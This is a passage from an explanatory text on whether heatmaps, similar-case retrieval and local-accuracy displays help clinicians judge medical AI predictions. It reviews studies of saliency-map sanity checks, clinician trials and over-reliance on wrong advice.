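A heatmap is meant to let the doctor check whether the prediction depended on the disease or on something irrelevant, such as a text marker in the corner of the film. If the heatmap highlights the marker, the doctor has a good reason to discount the prediction.

Checking a model with heatmaps is very useful to people who build or buy models. Selvaraju and colleagues report that heatmaps exposed bias in a training dataset and helped untrained people pick out the stronger of two networks, even when both had made the same prediction. But a doctor on a ward has to decide whether a single prediction is right, rather than which network is better.

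If the red area of a heatmap covers a hazy patch in the lung, a doctor can tell which part of the image mattered but not how the model interpreted it. The patch could be pneumonia, fluid or an old scar, and the heatmap could look the same in all three cases. The doctor may well have noticed the patch already.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons rated heatmaps from a model that graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on MRI scans. They expected the heatmaps to highlight the features inside the tumour that distinguish one grade from another. Highlighting the whole tumour doesn't do this, because a tumour is in the same place whatever its grade. The neurosurgeons also gave some types of MRI image priority over others, so they wanted the heatmaps to highlight the right type of image as well as the right spot.

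A wrong prediction can also come with a convincing map. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked neurosurgeons to rate from 0 to 10 how closely each map matched their own clinical judgement. The map for one scan that the model graded correctly received an average rating of only 3.1, while the map for another that it graded wrongly received 6.7. Jin and colleagues question the official diagnosis for the second scan, so the model may have been right. They chose these scans as illustrations, so the ratings don't show how often such mismatches occur.

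### Does the map depend on the model?

All of this assumes that the map accurately describes the model, which is doubtful for some methods. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. A map that describes what the network has learned should then change beyond recognition. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

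Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did the plain gradient, which scores each pixel by how much the output changes when that pixel changes. Guided Backpropagation, which is similar to the plain gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together to get finer detail, also failed. Both failing methods produced maps that looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

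After several layers of the model were randomised, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative scores was no longer related to the original. A person judging by eye could easily have mistaken the map for a genuine explanation. The same could happen with a chest X-ray, where a map that follows the outlines of the lungs looks anatomically sensible whatever the model has learned.

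*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the images and the task. On images with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label, the maps of trained networks highlighted that object and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. Failing on one set of images therefore doesn't rule out a method for every use, and a hospital would want results for its own type of scan. Passing doesn't prove much either, because a map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong area.

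### Does the map find the disease?

Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well Grad-CAM locates objects in everyday photographs. They drew a box around the largest highlighted region and compared it with a box that people had drawn around the object. The network named the wrong object in 30.4% of the photographs, and either the name or the box was wrong in 56.5%. So when the name was right, the box was still wrong nearly 38% of the time. The 56.5% error was only slightly lower than the closest rival method's 57.2%, but it was impressive for a network that had never learned from marked locations. However, a tumour or a small patch of pneumonia usually takes up much less of a medical image than a cat does of an everyday photograph.

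*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gulum and colleagues (2024) had ten radiologists assess several kinds of heatmap for prostate lesions on MRI. The radiologists found the maps hard to interpret, said they had no clinical use and trusted the system less because of them. They mainly blamed inaccurate localisation. In a companion study, the maps did not help ten clinicians detect more lesions.

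### 51 studies of clinicians

Ud Din and colleagues' paper is a systematic review, published in May 2026, of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations for medical images. Thirty-seven of the studies used attribution methods, the group that includes heatmaps, and 20 used Grad-CAM. The review sorts the results by what the researchers explicitly measured:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
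|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only six studies explicitly tested safety, meaning whether explanations reduce over-reliance. Two had positive results, but neither result came from an ordinary heatmap. One system showed clinicians similar cases, and the other gave them arguments for and against a diagnosis. In one of the negative studies, which involved 28 clinicians and breast cancer images, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed.

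The 24 positive results for trust are weak evidence in favour of heatmaps because so few studies checked whether participants placed the extra trust in correct predictions. Clinicians' reports of their own understanding are not very reliable either. In one of the better studies in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood what the system showed them.

Ud Din and colleagues rate 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk. (These add up to 52, so one of the figures must be slightly off.) They scored each study on five quality criteria and then adjusted for the number of clinicians. A study with fewer than ten clinicians counted as high-risk however well it was designed, and a study needed at least 20 to count as low-risk. The median study had ten.

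In studies this small, one or two enthusiasts can make the average positive, and researchers cannot tell a small benefit from chance. Counting positive studies makes this worse, because a study with three clinicians counts as much as one with 97. Ud Din and colleagues also could not pool the results into a single estimate because the methods varied too much, and 21 of the studies relied on expert inspection or questionnaires instead of measuring diagnostic behaviour. So 24 out of 33 doesn't mean that heatmaps have a 73% chance of increasing trust. The six safety studies are too few to show whether heatmaps work as a safeguard, only that nobody has yet made a good case for them.

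Another problem is how the review counts positive results. It includes the neurosurgeon study by Jin and colleagues among the 23 positive results for decisions because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that rise came before the neurosurgeons saw a heatmap.

### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

Jin and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to decide whether the tumour on each of 25 MRI scans was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the neurosurgeon first decided alone, then saw an AI model's prediction and could change the answer, then saw a heatmap and could change it again. The model was right on 88% of the scans.

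The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the image many times, calculates the gradient for every pixel each time and averages the gradients. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 methods and chose SmoothGrad because it reflected the model's workings most faithfully, so a careless choice of method probably doesn't explain the findings that followed.

The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% when they worked alone, 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they saw both the prediction and the heatmap. The first increase was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the second was not (p = 0.35). With the heatmap, they did no better than the model alone would have.

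Jin and colleagues also published counts of individual decisions, which make it possible to separate over-reliance from under-reliance:

| Wrong decisions by the neurosurgeons | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was right (670 decisions) | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| When the model was wrong (89 decisions) | 39 | 47 | 46 |

After seeing the model's prediction, the neurosurgeons corrected 36 mistakes and made 8 new ones. When they then saw the heatmap, they changed only 13 of 759 decisions, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse. They accepted 53% of the model's wrong predictions before seeing the heatmap and 52% after.

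Jin and colleagues argue that the maps could not help a doctor recognise a wrong prediction because they gave no explicit reasons and did not describe clinical features. This fits what the six neurosurgeons in the earlier study had wanted. The order of events may also have mattered, because each neurosurgeon had already answered the same question twice when the heatmap appeared, and some may have stopped thinking about it. The effect might be larger, in either direction, if the prediction and the map were shown together.

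Many of the neurosurgeons had little interest in the maps. Before each map appeared, they were asked whether they wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. They were more likely to want it when they disagreed with the model, which is when an explanation could be most useful. Their trust in the model rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 after they saw its accuracy figures, and was 6.6 after they went through the scans with the maps.

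### Head scans and brain bleeds

A larger study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, sounds more favourable. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions plus annotations drawn on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time.

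When the AI was right, annotated predictions raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI. For a clinician who gets 80% of scans right unaided, that would mean about 88%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations, because clinicians who saw them also saw the prediction. As in the strep throat study, anything that makes people follow a correct AI will improve their accuracy. Participants rated the annotated predictions as slightly more useful than the plain ones.

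The trial also found that rejecting correct advice did more damage overall than accepting wrong advice. This may be partly because correct advice was four times as common, so participants had more chances to reject it. With a less accurate model, accepting wrong advice could easily do more damage.

### Deliberately biased models

The most direct test of heatmaps as a safeguard is a randomised survey by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Everyone read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Six of the nine came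 with AI predictions, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient-safety website. Three of those six came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps showed the problem by highlighting irrelevant parts of the chest X-ray, such as areas of low bone density.

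Malcom and Smith report that clinicians' baseline accuracy was about 73% in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of a study by its researchers. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. Malcom and Smith do not say whether the 1.5-point difference was statistically significant. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover. Without heatmaps, about four sound predictions would be needed to offset one biased prediction.

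This failure is more informative than one caused by an inaccurate map, because the maps did contain the warning. To use it, a clinician had to notice that the colour was on bone and not on lung, recognise low bone density as a sign of old age, and work out that the model had used age as a substitute for evidence of pneumonia. She then had to return to her own diagnosis without knowing whether the model was wrong about this patient, since some 80-year-olds with respiratory failure do have pneumonia. Jabbour made a similar point to Malcom and Smith, saying that clinicians must understand what the explanation is communicating.

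Other experiments had similar results. Ud Din and colleagues describe one by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps didn't reduce over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions, with or without added figures. Ud Din and colleagues left this study out of their review's main count because the researchers had designed the explanations by hand. For the same reason, the faults of Grad-CAM and similar methods can't explain the result. In an eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

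### Heatmaps in two emergency departments

Survey participants have time to study a heatmap, and their mistakes don't harm patients. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes the use of heatmaps in patient care at UC San Diego Health during the first wave of the pandemic. The software analysed 1,855 chest X-rays from the hospital system's emergency departments and added a coloured version beside each original. Research assistants questioned 45 physicians about 202 of the X-rays while the physicians were at work.

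In 41 of the 202 cases (20%), the physician said that the map had contributed to a decision. It affected the treatment plan in 12 cases, the choice of tests in 11 and the final diagnosis in 6. Several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the map, and some of those tests came back positive. Residents reported an effect in 26% of cases and senior physicians in 17%.

Ud Din and colleagues cite this deployment as evidence that physicians did not change their decisions when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. Neither part of that description matches Carlile and colleagues' paper. Some physicians reported changing their decisions, although the study had no comparison group and did not check whether the changes were improvements. Answering was optional, so physicians who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond.

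The model estimated the probability of pneumonia at each pixel, from 0% to 100%, and the software drew those estimates as colours. The heatmap was therefore the prediction itself, rather than an explanation of one like a Grad-CAM map. Carlile and colleagues chose the map over a single number so that physicians would interpret it together with the rest of the patient's clinical picture.

A doctor can use a CT scan to check a heatmap that shows the model's probability of pneumonia in each area of the lungs. If the lower left lung is red, the model gives a high probability of pneumonia there, and the scan can confirm or refute that. She can't check a Grad-CAM map this way, because red there means only that the area raised the model's score, and no scan of the patient can show whether it did.

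## Retrieval of similar past cases

Feature scores and heatmaps describe how a model reached its prediction. Similar-case retrieval adds information they lack about what happened in past cases. If the model gives the invented patient a 72% chance of deteriorating, the doctor can look at the ten past patients who most resembled this one and count how many deteriorated. How informative the count is depends on how the software defines resemblance, which it can do in very different ways.

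### Finding the nearest cases

In nearest-neighbour retrieval, the software first represents every case as a list of numbers. A category, such as the type of ward, becomes a row of zeros and ones. The invented patient's list has only two numbers, a lactate of 4.2 and a breathing rate of 28. The software then calculates the distance between this list and each past patient's list, and shows the closest patients with their confirmed outcomes.

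A common choice of distance is

d = √( Σ over features i of [ (xᵢ − cᵢ) ÷ sᵢ ]² )

where xᵢ is the present patient's value for feature i, cᵢ is the past patient's value, and sᵢ is a scale for that feature, such as how much it typically varies between patients.

The way features are scaled can change which past patient ranks as most similar. Suppose a new patient has a lactate of 4.2 and a breathing rate of 28. One past patient had the same lactate but a breathing rate of 24, and another had the same breathing rate but a normal lactate of 1.2. Without scaling, their distances from the new patient are 4 and 3, so the patient with the normal lactate ranks first. If each difference is divided by the feature's typical variation, 1.5 for lactate and 5 for breathing rate, the distances become 0.8 and 2.0. The order reverses, and the doctor sees a different "most similar patient" because of a setting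 she probably doesn't know about.

The software also returns the nearest patients even when none of them is similar. If the invented patient had a rare blood disease that the hospital had never treated, the software would still return ten records. The doctor would need to see how distant each record is, or the software would need a cut-off beyond which it reports that it found nobody similar.

### Similarity set by experts

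Case-based reasoning is a branch of AI that solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. It works in a four-step cycle: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution if it doesn't fit, and retain the new case for future use. Granviken, Vasseljen and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Support for Managing Common Musculoskeletal Pain Disorders*, used this approach to build SupportPrim PT, a system for Norwegian physiotherapists. They chose it partly because physiotherapists already work similarly, by recalling earlier patients who did well and adapting those patients' treatments.

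The system compares patients on 29 attributes. The developers gave each attribute a weight and wrote rules for how similar any two values are, from 0 to 1. Overall similarity is the weighted average:

similarity = Σ wᵢ × simᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Granviken and colleagues illustrate the calculation with five of the attributes. These are the two closest matches for their example patient:

| Attribute (weight) | New patient | Patient A | Similarity of A | Patient B | Similarity of B |
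|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental distress (8) | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Expectations (4) | 8 | 7 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Pain sites (2) | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Sleep (4) | Moderate | Moderate | 1.0 | Great | 0.6 |
| Work ability (4) | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 7 | 1.0 |
| **Overall** | | | **0.93** | | **0.87** |

For patient A, mental distress contributes 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. The other four attributes match perfectly, so they contribute their full weights, a total of 14. Dividing the sum of 20.4 by the combined weight of 22 gives 0.93. Patient B matches perfectly on mental distress, the attribute with the largest weight, but has a lower overall score because the other attributes match less closely.

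The rules contain medical knowledge that a plain distance measure lacks, and a physiotherapist can read them and disagree with them. Two pain ratings up to 2 points apart count as identical, because a difference that small has no clinical importance. Being physically active on five days a week counts the same as on six or seven, but one active day and none have a similarity of only 0.4.

To test the matching, Granviken and colleagues paired each of the 105 patients in their collection with the most similar other patient and compared their scores on two standard questionnaires. The pairs differed by an average of 9.3 points on a 100-point scale of disability risk and 5.6 points on a 56-point scale of musculoskeletal health. Judging by the spread of scores in the group, two randomly chosen patients would differ by about 17.6 and 9.6 points, so the matching worked. But some of this agreement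 was inevitable, because the disability questionnaire overlaps heavily with the 29 attributes. A larger collection of 486 patients gave slightly closer matches.

Better matching did not lead to better results for patients. In *Personalised decision support in the management of patients with musculoskeletal pain*, Granviken, Meisingset and colleagues (2024) randomised 44 physiotherapists to use the system alongside usual care or to give usual care alone, and included 724 of their patients. After 12 weeks, 55.4% of patients in the system group said they had improved, compared with 54.8% in the usual-care group. Function improved by a clinically important amount in 59.7% of the system group and 70.3% of the usual-care group, a difference that was statistically significant but smaller than the 15 points the researchers had specified in advance.

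The trial doesn't explain this result, but the system had two obvious weaknesses. Its collection stayed at 105 patients throughout, so the best match for a new patient may often have been a poor one. It also showed only past patients whose treatment had succeeded. If eight out of ten of them did strengthening exercises, a physiotherapist couldn't tell from these cases whether the exercises had helped or were just as common among patients who didn't recover.

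The physiotherapists used similar cases as a source of treatment ideas and had no separate prediction to check. The trial is therefore a warning about case-based advice in general, but it doesn't show whether similar cases can help a user judge a model's prediction.

### Similarity learned by a neural network

Nobody could write similarity rules for the pixels of an X-ray, so image retrieval usually relies on a neural network. The network uses weights set by training, which no expert can read, to turn an image into a series of lists of numbers. The last list determines the prediction. Images that the network treats alike have similar final lists, so software can find similar images by measuring the distance between those lists. Software can retrieve texts, such as earlier court judgments, in the same way.

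Learned similarity depends on how the model represents a case, which may differ from how a doctor sees it. Suppose the invented patient's X-ray shows an old scar that the network mistakes for pneumonia. The network's list for this image will then resemble its lists for pneumonia, and the retrieved images may mostly be confirmed pneumonia, whereas an experienced radiologist would have looked for images of other scars. The retrieved images would seem to support the prediction, even though they were selected because of the same mistake.

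The model's own measure of similarity is useful for judging how reliable the model is. If the images it ranks nearest to the patient's include five cases of pneumonia and five scars, the doctor learns that the model does not distinguish the two well. A clinically sensible definition of similarity is probably better for estimating what will happen to the patient.

One possible remedy is to let the user correct the search. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making*, Cai and colleagues (2019) did this with SMILY, a tool that finds similar images for pathologists. Twelve pathologists each examined three images with SMILY's refinement tools and three with a conventional interface. Two of the six images contained an irrelevant feature that was larger than the relevant one, which could easily lead an automatic search to return the wrong images.

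The pathologists rated SMILY as more useful for diagnosis and less effort to use, and said they trusted it more. These ratings don't show that their diagnoses improved. The researchers had deliberately picked images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed, so it would also have been hard to tell which diagnoses were right.

Some systems instead show prototypes, which are typical examples of a category. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a guide to designing explanations for people without technical training, lists similar and prototypical examples as separate forms of explanation. For the invented patient, a similar case would be someone with nearly the same lactate and breathing rate, while a prototype would be a textbook case of deterioration and might look nothing like this patient.

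Some networks learn prototypes during training and base their predictions on how closely a new image resembles them. These prototypes may not make sense to a doctor. *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* describes such a network for three-dimensional breast X-rays. Two radiologists rated five benign and five malignant prototypes and found the benign ones more clinically meaningful.

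Prototypes can also be too persuasive. In *Proto-Caps*, six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules using the model's prediction alone, the prediction with scores for the nodule's attributes, or the prediction with both scores and prototypes. The explanations raised the radiologists' accuracy when the model was right, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when the model was wrong.

### What happened to similar patients, and how often the model was right

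A list of past cases can give the doctor two kinds of information that are easy to confuse. The outcomes show what happened to similar patients. The local accuracy shows how often the model was right about them. Suppose the ten past patients nearest to the invented one had these results:

| | Deteriorated | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicted "will deteriorate"** | 4 | 4 |
| **Model predicted "will stay stable"** | 0 | 2 |

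Four of the ten deteriorated. The model was right about those four and about two who stayed stable, so its local accuracy is 60%, compared with 88% overall.

The outcomes suggest a risk of about 40%. This is well below the model's 72%, but it is still twice the ward average and may be reason enough to check on the patient more often. The local accuracy of 60% suggests that the model is less reliable than usual for patients like this one. It is not an estimate of the patient's risk, and it doesn't show whether the model's predictions tend to be too high or too low.

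If the model had predicted "will stay stable" for all ten patients, it would still have been right about six of them, but its mistakes would all have been missed deteriorations instead of the false alarms in the table. So it helps to show the two kinds of mistake separately. The model has predicted deterioration for the present patient, but only four of the eight similar patients with the same prediction deteriorated.

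Ten patients are too few for precise estimates. A standard 95% interval runs from about 31% to 83% for the local accuracy and from 17% to 69% for the risk. The risk interval just excludes the model's 72% but includes the ward average of 20%, so the doctor couldn't be confident from these ten cases alone that the patient was at above-average risk.

The evidence that the model does worse than usual here is a little stronger, because 88% lies outside the interval for local accuracy. If the model were correct for 88% of such patients, it would be correct for six or fewer out of ten only about 2% of the time. But if the software made this check for 100 patients, about two would have a figure this low by chance.

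Using 100 similar patients instead of ten would narrow the interval around a local accuracy of 60% to roughly 50–69%. But the hundredth-nearest patient might not be much like the current patient. A hospital with more records can have both close matches and a narrow interval, except for unusual patients, for whom the doctor may need help most.

### 302 people diagnosing skin lesions

Similar images brought no benefit in the largest experiment that tested them. For *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. The participants chose one of seven diagnoses for each image of a pigmented skin lesion, first alone and then with one of four aids. A neural network supplied three: a probability for each diagnosis, a single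 probability that the lesion was malignant, and a set of similar images with known diagnoses. The fourth showed how often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis.

| Aid | Effect on accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.6 seconds |
| Network's probability for each diagnosis | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| Network's probability of malignancy | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
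| Similar images | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Earlier raters' choices | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

Participants could enlarge the thumbnails of similar images to examine them. They did this rarely, and less often as the test went on.

When participants saw the similar images, they did not also see the network's diagnosis. They had to compare the lesion with the retrieved images, decide which similarities mattered, and work out a diagnosis. With the probabilities, they could read off the diagnosis the network rated most likely. The network had scored 80.3% on a standard test set, well above the participants' unaided 63.6%, so following it was usually a good idea. The experiment therefore shows that similar images are a slow substitute for a prediction, but not whether they help people judge one.

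The probabilities didn't make participants good at spotting the network's errors either. In another test, Tschandl and colleagues changed the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability whenever the network had been right. Among 155 participants, the median result went from a gain of 9.5 percentage points to a loss of 6.3, and even the most experienced group did worse than they had alone. The researchers didn't repeat this test with similar images, which might have shown participants that something was wrong.

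Tschandl and colleagues leave open the possibility that similar images can help. They point out that there are many ways to retrieve and display them, and mention the refinement tools for pathologists as a promising example.

### Two examples with the right answers

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed participants similar cases beside a prediction, with much better results. Thirteen participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and another 13 guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant first decided 16 cases alone, then decided them again with the model's prediction, eight with LIME feature scores and eight with the two most similar cases from the training data. Each similar case was shown with the model's prediction for it and the true answer.

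With similar cases, participants were right 71.1% of the time on incomes and 71.2% on biographies. They were right 60.6% and 64.4% of the time with feature scores, and 61.1% and 60.0% when deciding alone. The model was right on 62.5% of the cases, so only the participants with similar cases clearly beat both the model and their own unaided decisions. They couldn't have reached this accuracy by copying the true answers of the two similar cases, which would have made them right about 60% of the time.

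The published counts show where the advantage came from. Adding the two tasks together gives:

| Right decisions by participants | With feature scores | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| When the model was right (130 decisions) | 114 | 114 |
| When the model was wrong (78 decisions) | 16 | 34 |

The whole difference came from cases the model got wrong. Some of it was luck, because participants happened to do better alone on the cases later shown with similar examples (38 right out of 78, against 31). Even so, feature scores roughly halved participants' success on cases the model got wrong, while similar examples lowered it only slightly.

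The most effective warning was a display showing that the model had been wrong about both similar cases. Many participants became eager to find fault with the prediction once they noticed the two errors. When the prediction was wrong, participants reached the right answer in 20 of 23 decisions with this display, compared with 5 of 22 when the model had been wrong about only one similar case and 9 of 33 when it had been right about both. The double error never appeared beside a correct prediction, so it gave no false alarms in this experiment, but this result comes from only a few cases, which different participants saw repeatedly.

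Participants' comments suggest that the examples also taught them about the task. One participant first thought a biography described a psychologist, but switched to teacher after noticing that a similar biography mentioned the same organisation. Others used the examples to check their first impression, while feature scores tended to draw their attention away from the case itself. However, when participants had answered wrongly on their own and the model was right, feature scores were somewhat more likely than similar cases to change their minds.

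Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory. The advantage of similar cases over no AI was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (p = 0.07). No group saw predictions without an explanation, so the study can't show how much the similar cases added to a bare prediction. Most participants had plenty of experience with machine learning, and probably understood at once what two wrong predictions implied. They also had to explain their thinking aloud, which made the examples harder to ignore than Tschandl and colleagues' thumbnails.

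Chen and colleagues' ranking is not settled, since an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, which they cite, found that feature scores did better than examples. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) uses the income results as a human benchmark for testing whether language models can stand in for participants in such studies, but 13 people is a small sample for a benchmark.

### Local accuracy as a single number

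Designers can also spare users the work of reading past cases by showing only the model's accuracy on similar cases, or local accuracy. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 online participants, who judged whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was right on 32 of the 40 cases. To find similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, to predict where the model would make mistakes. People who ended up in the same final group counted as similar. Participants saw a line such as "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

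| Information shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and local accuracy | 81.5% |

Only the participants shown a confidence score or local accuracy did significantly better than those without AI. Overall accuracy made very little difference, which is unsurprising because it is the same for every case.

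In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue, evidently from the same experiment, that doctors should see how a system performed on similar past cases (its local accuracy). They write that this information was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The earlier paper's figures don't support that claim. By design, half of the model's eight mistakes came with a high confidence score and high local accuracy. Compared with showing the prediction alone, showing local accuracy raised the odds that participants would follow these mistakes by a factor of about 1.9. Showing the confidence score raised them by a factor of 2.8, but the difference between the two aids was not significant. At most, local accuracy may have been less harmful than the confidence score.

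When a wrong prediction came with a low figure, both aids cut the odds that participants followed it by 40–45%. The good and bad effects roughly cancelled out, so neither aid significantly changed how often participants followed wrong predictions overall. Both aids made participants more likely to follow right predictions, with the local accuracy roughly doubling the odds. The better scores therefore came mainly from less under-reliance, whereas in Chen and colleagues' experiment similar cases helped by avoiding over-reliance.

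The experiment also can't show whether local accuracy adds anything to a confidence score. Behzad and colleagues chose cases in which both figures were above 80% or both were below it, so the two never conflicted. The invented patient has a confidence score of 72% and a local accuracy of 60%, and both would be reasons for caution. A more interesting test would use a patient with a confidence score of 95% and a local accuracy of 60%.

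The local accuracy was fairly crude. The decision tree correctly predicted whether the model would be right only 66% of the time. The researchers also trained the tree on the same data as the model, which was right on about 90% of those cases but only 80% of new ones. A hospital that looked for similar patients in the model's training data could make the same mistake and give its doctors a local accuracy that was too high. It should use patients the model did not train on.

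### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments gave people different things under the name of similar cases, and compared them with different alternatives:

| | Skin lesions | Incomes and biographies | Incomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 302, mostly dermatologists or residents | 26, mostly experienced with machine learning | 272 members of the public |
| **Model's prediction shown** | No | Yes | Yes |
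| **Form of the aid** | Images with diagnoses | Two cases with true answers and the model's predictions | One percentage |
| **Compared with** | No aid | No AI, feature scores | No AI, prediction only |
| **Model's accuracy** | About 80% | 62.5% | 80% |

The most important difference is probably whether people could see the model's past mistakes. The dermatologists saw what similar lesions had turned out to be, but not how the network would have classified them, so they couldn't tell how accurate it was on such cases. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment could see the model's errors directly. Behzad and colleagues turned the errors into a percentage, which is quicker to read but doesn't let the user judge whether the "similar" people are really similar.

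The model's accuracy also matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues deliberately included many cases that their models got wrong, although the models were right on 75–81% of ordinary cases. Suppose the model had been right 80% of the time, and participants had kept the same success rates on the cases it got right and on those it got wrong. They would then have scored about 79% with similar cases and 74% with feature scores. Similar cases would still have been the better aid, but participants would no longer have beaten the model.

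None of these experiments had doctors use a prediction and its local accuracy together. The closest evidence in medicine comes from one study in Ud Din and colleagues' review of medical imaging. In that study, a system that showed clinicians similar cases reduced over-reliance.

### Examples that can only agree

Similar cases can't warn anyone if the software retrieves only those that support the prediction. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a display of this kind on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Beside each chest X-ray and the AI's diagnosis, the software showed four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of that same diagnosis. The idea was that a physician would notice if the patient's X-ray didn't match. Each physician diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each display:

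| Physicians' accuracy | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and heatmap | Diagnosis and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 45% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| When the AI was wrong | 24% | 27% | 25% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that the examples outperformed the other displays. But the lead over a bare diagnosis was only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points on each figure, and it disappeared when the AI was wrong. The researchers also suggest that physicians trusted the AI too much, but their figures provide little support for this. Physicians did just as badly on the same X-rays without AI, probably because those X-rays were difficult.

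If the AI wrongly diagnoses a collapsed lung, all four examples will show collapsed lungs, and the physician will see no examples of the condition the patient has. She may notice a mismatch, but she may also find some resemblance because she is looking for one. It would be fairer to retrieve the nearest cases whatever their diagnosis, or to show examples of the two most likely diagnoses side by side.

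A larger study tested two kinds of explanation, boxes drawn around the suspicious area and example images. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with example images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, too close to count as a real difference. Physicians took longer to accept or reject the advice with example images than with boxes, but the images gave them no measurable protection against wrong advice. These images too were typical examples of the AI's diagnosis, so they couldn't show how often the AI had been wrong about similar X-rays.

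### Past outcomes and other people's records

Even a complete and accurate list of similar patients can mislead, because their outcomes depend on how the staff treated them. Six of the ten patients most similar to the invented one stayed stable. They may never have been in danger, or a nurse may have noticed their high lactate and called a doctor early enough to prevent deterioration. In both cases they are recorded as stable, and the software counts the model's warning as a mistake. A doctor who relaxed because only four of the ten had deteriorated might withhold the care that had kept the other six stable.

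This also distorts the local accuracy. More warnings will look like false alarms when a ward responds to them well. Showing what treatment each patient received would help, but with ten patients the doctor could only guess at what would have happened without that treatment.

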